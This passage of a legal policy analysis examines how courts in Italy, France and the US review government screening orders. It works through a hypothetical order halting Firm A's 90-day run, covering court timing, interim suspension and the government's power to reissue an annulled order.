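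Courts in other countries would apply these tests differently. According to Garofoli, French administrative judges can re-examine the merits of a screening decision, while US courts review little more than the procedure behind the president's decisions on foreign investment. An order that survived in Rome because the judges deferred to the cabinet might therefore fail in Paris.

A court victory may come too late to help the lab. TAR Lazio decided the UniCredit case 85 days after the cabinet's decree, which was fast because the bid had a deadline. If the cabinet halted Firm A on the first day of its 90-day run and the court also took 85 days, the judgment would arrive five days before the run was due to end. Manta Aircraft waited about 17 months for a final ruling on its joint venture. Firm A could ask for an interim suspension, but a judge would hesitate to let a possibly dangerous run continue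 before hearing the case.

Annulment might not end the dispute either. When TAR Lazio struck down parts of the UniCredit decree, it expressly left the government free to use its powers again. The cabinet could correct the order's reasoning, shorten its term and issue a new version against Firm A, which would have to go back to court to challenge it.
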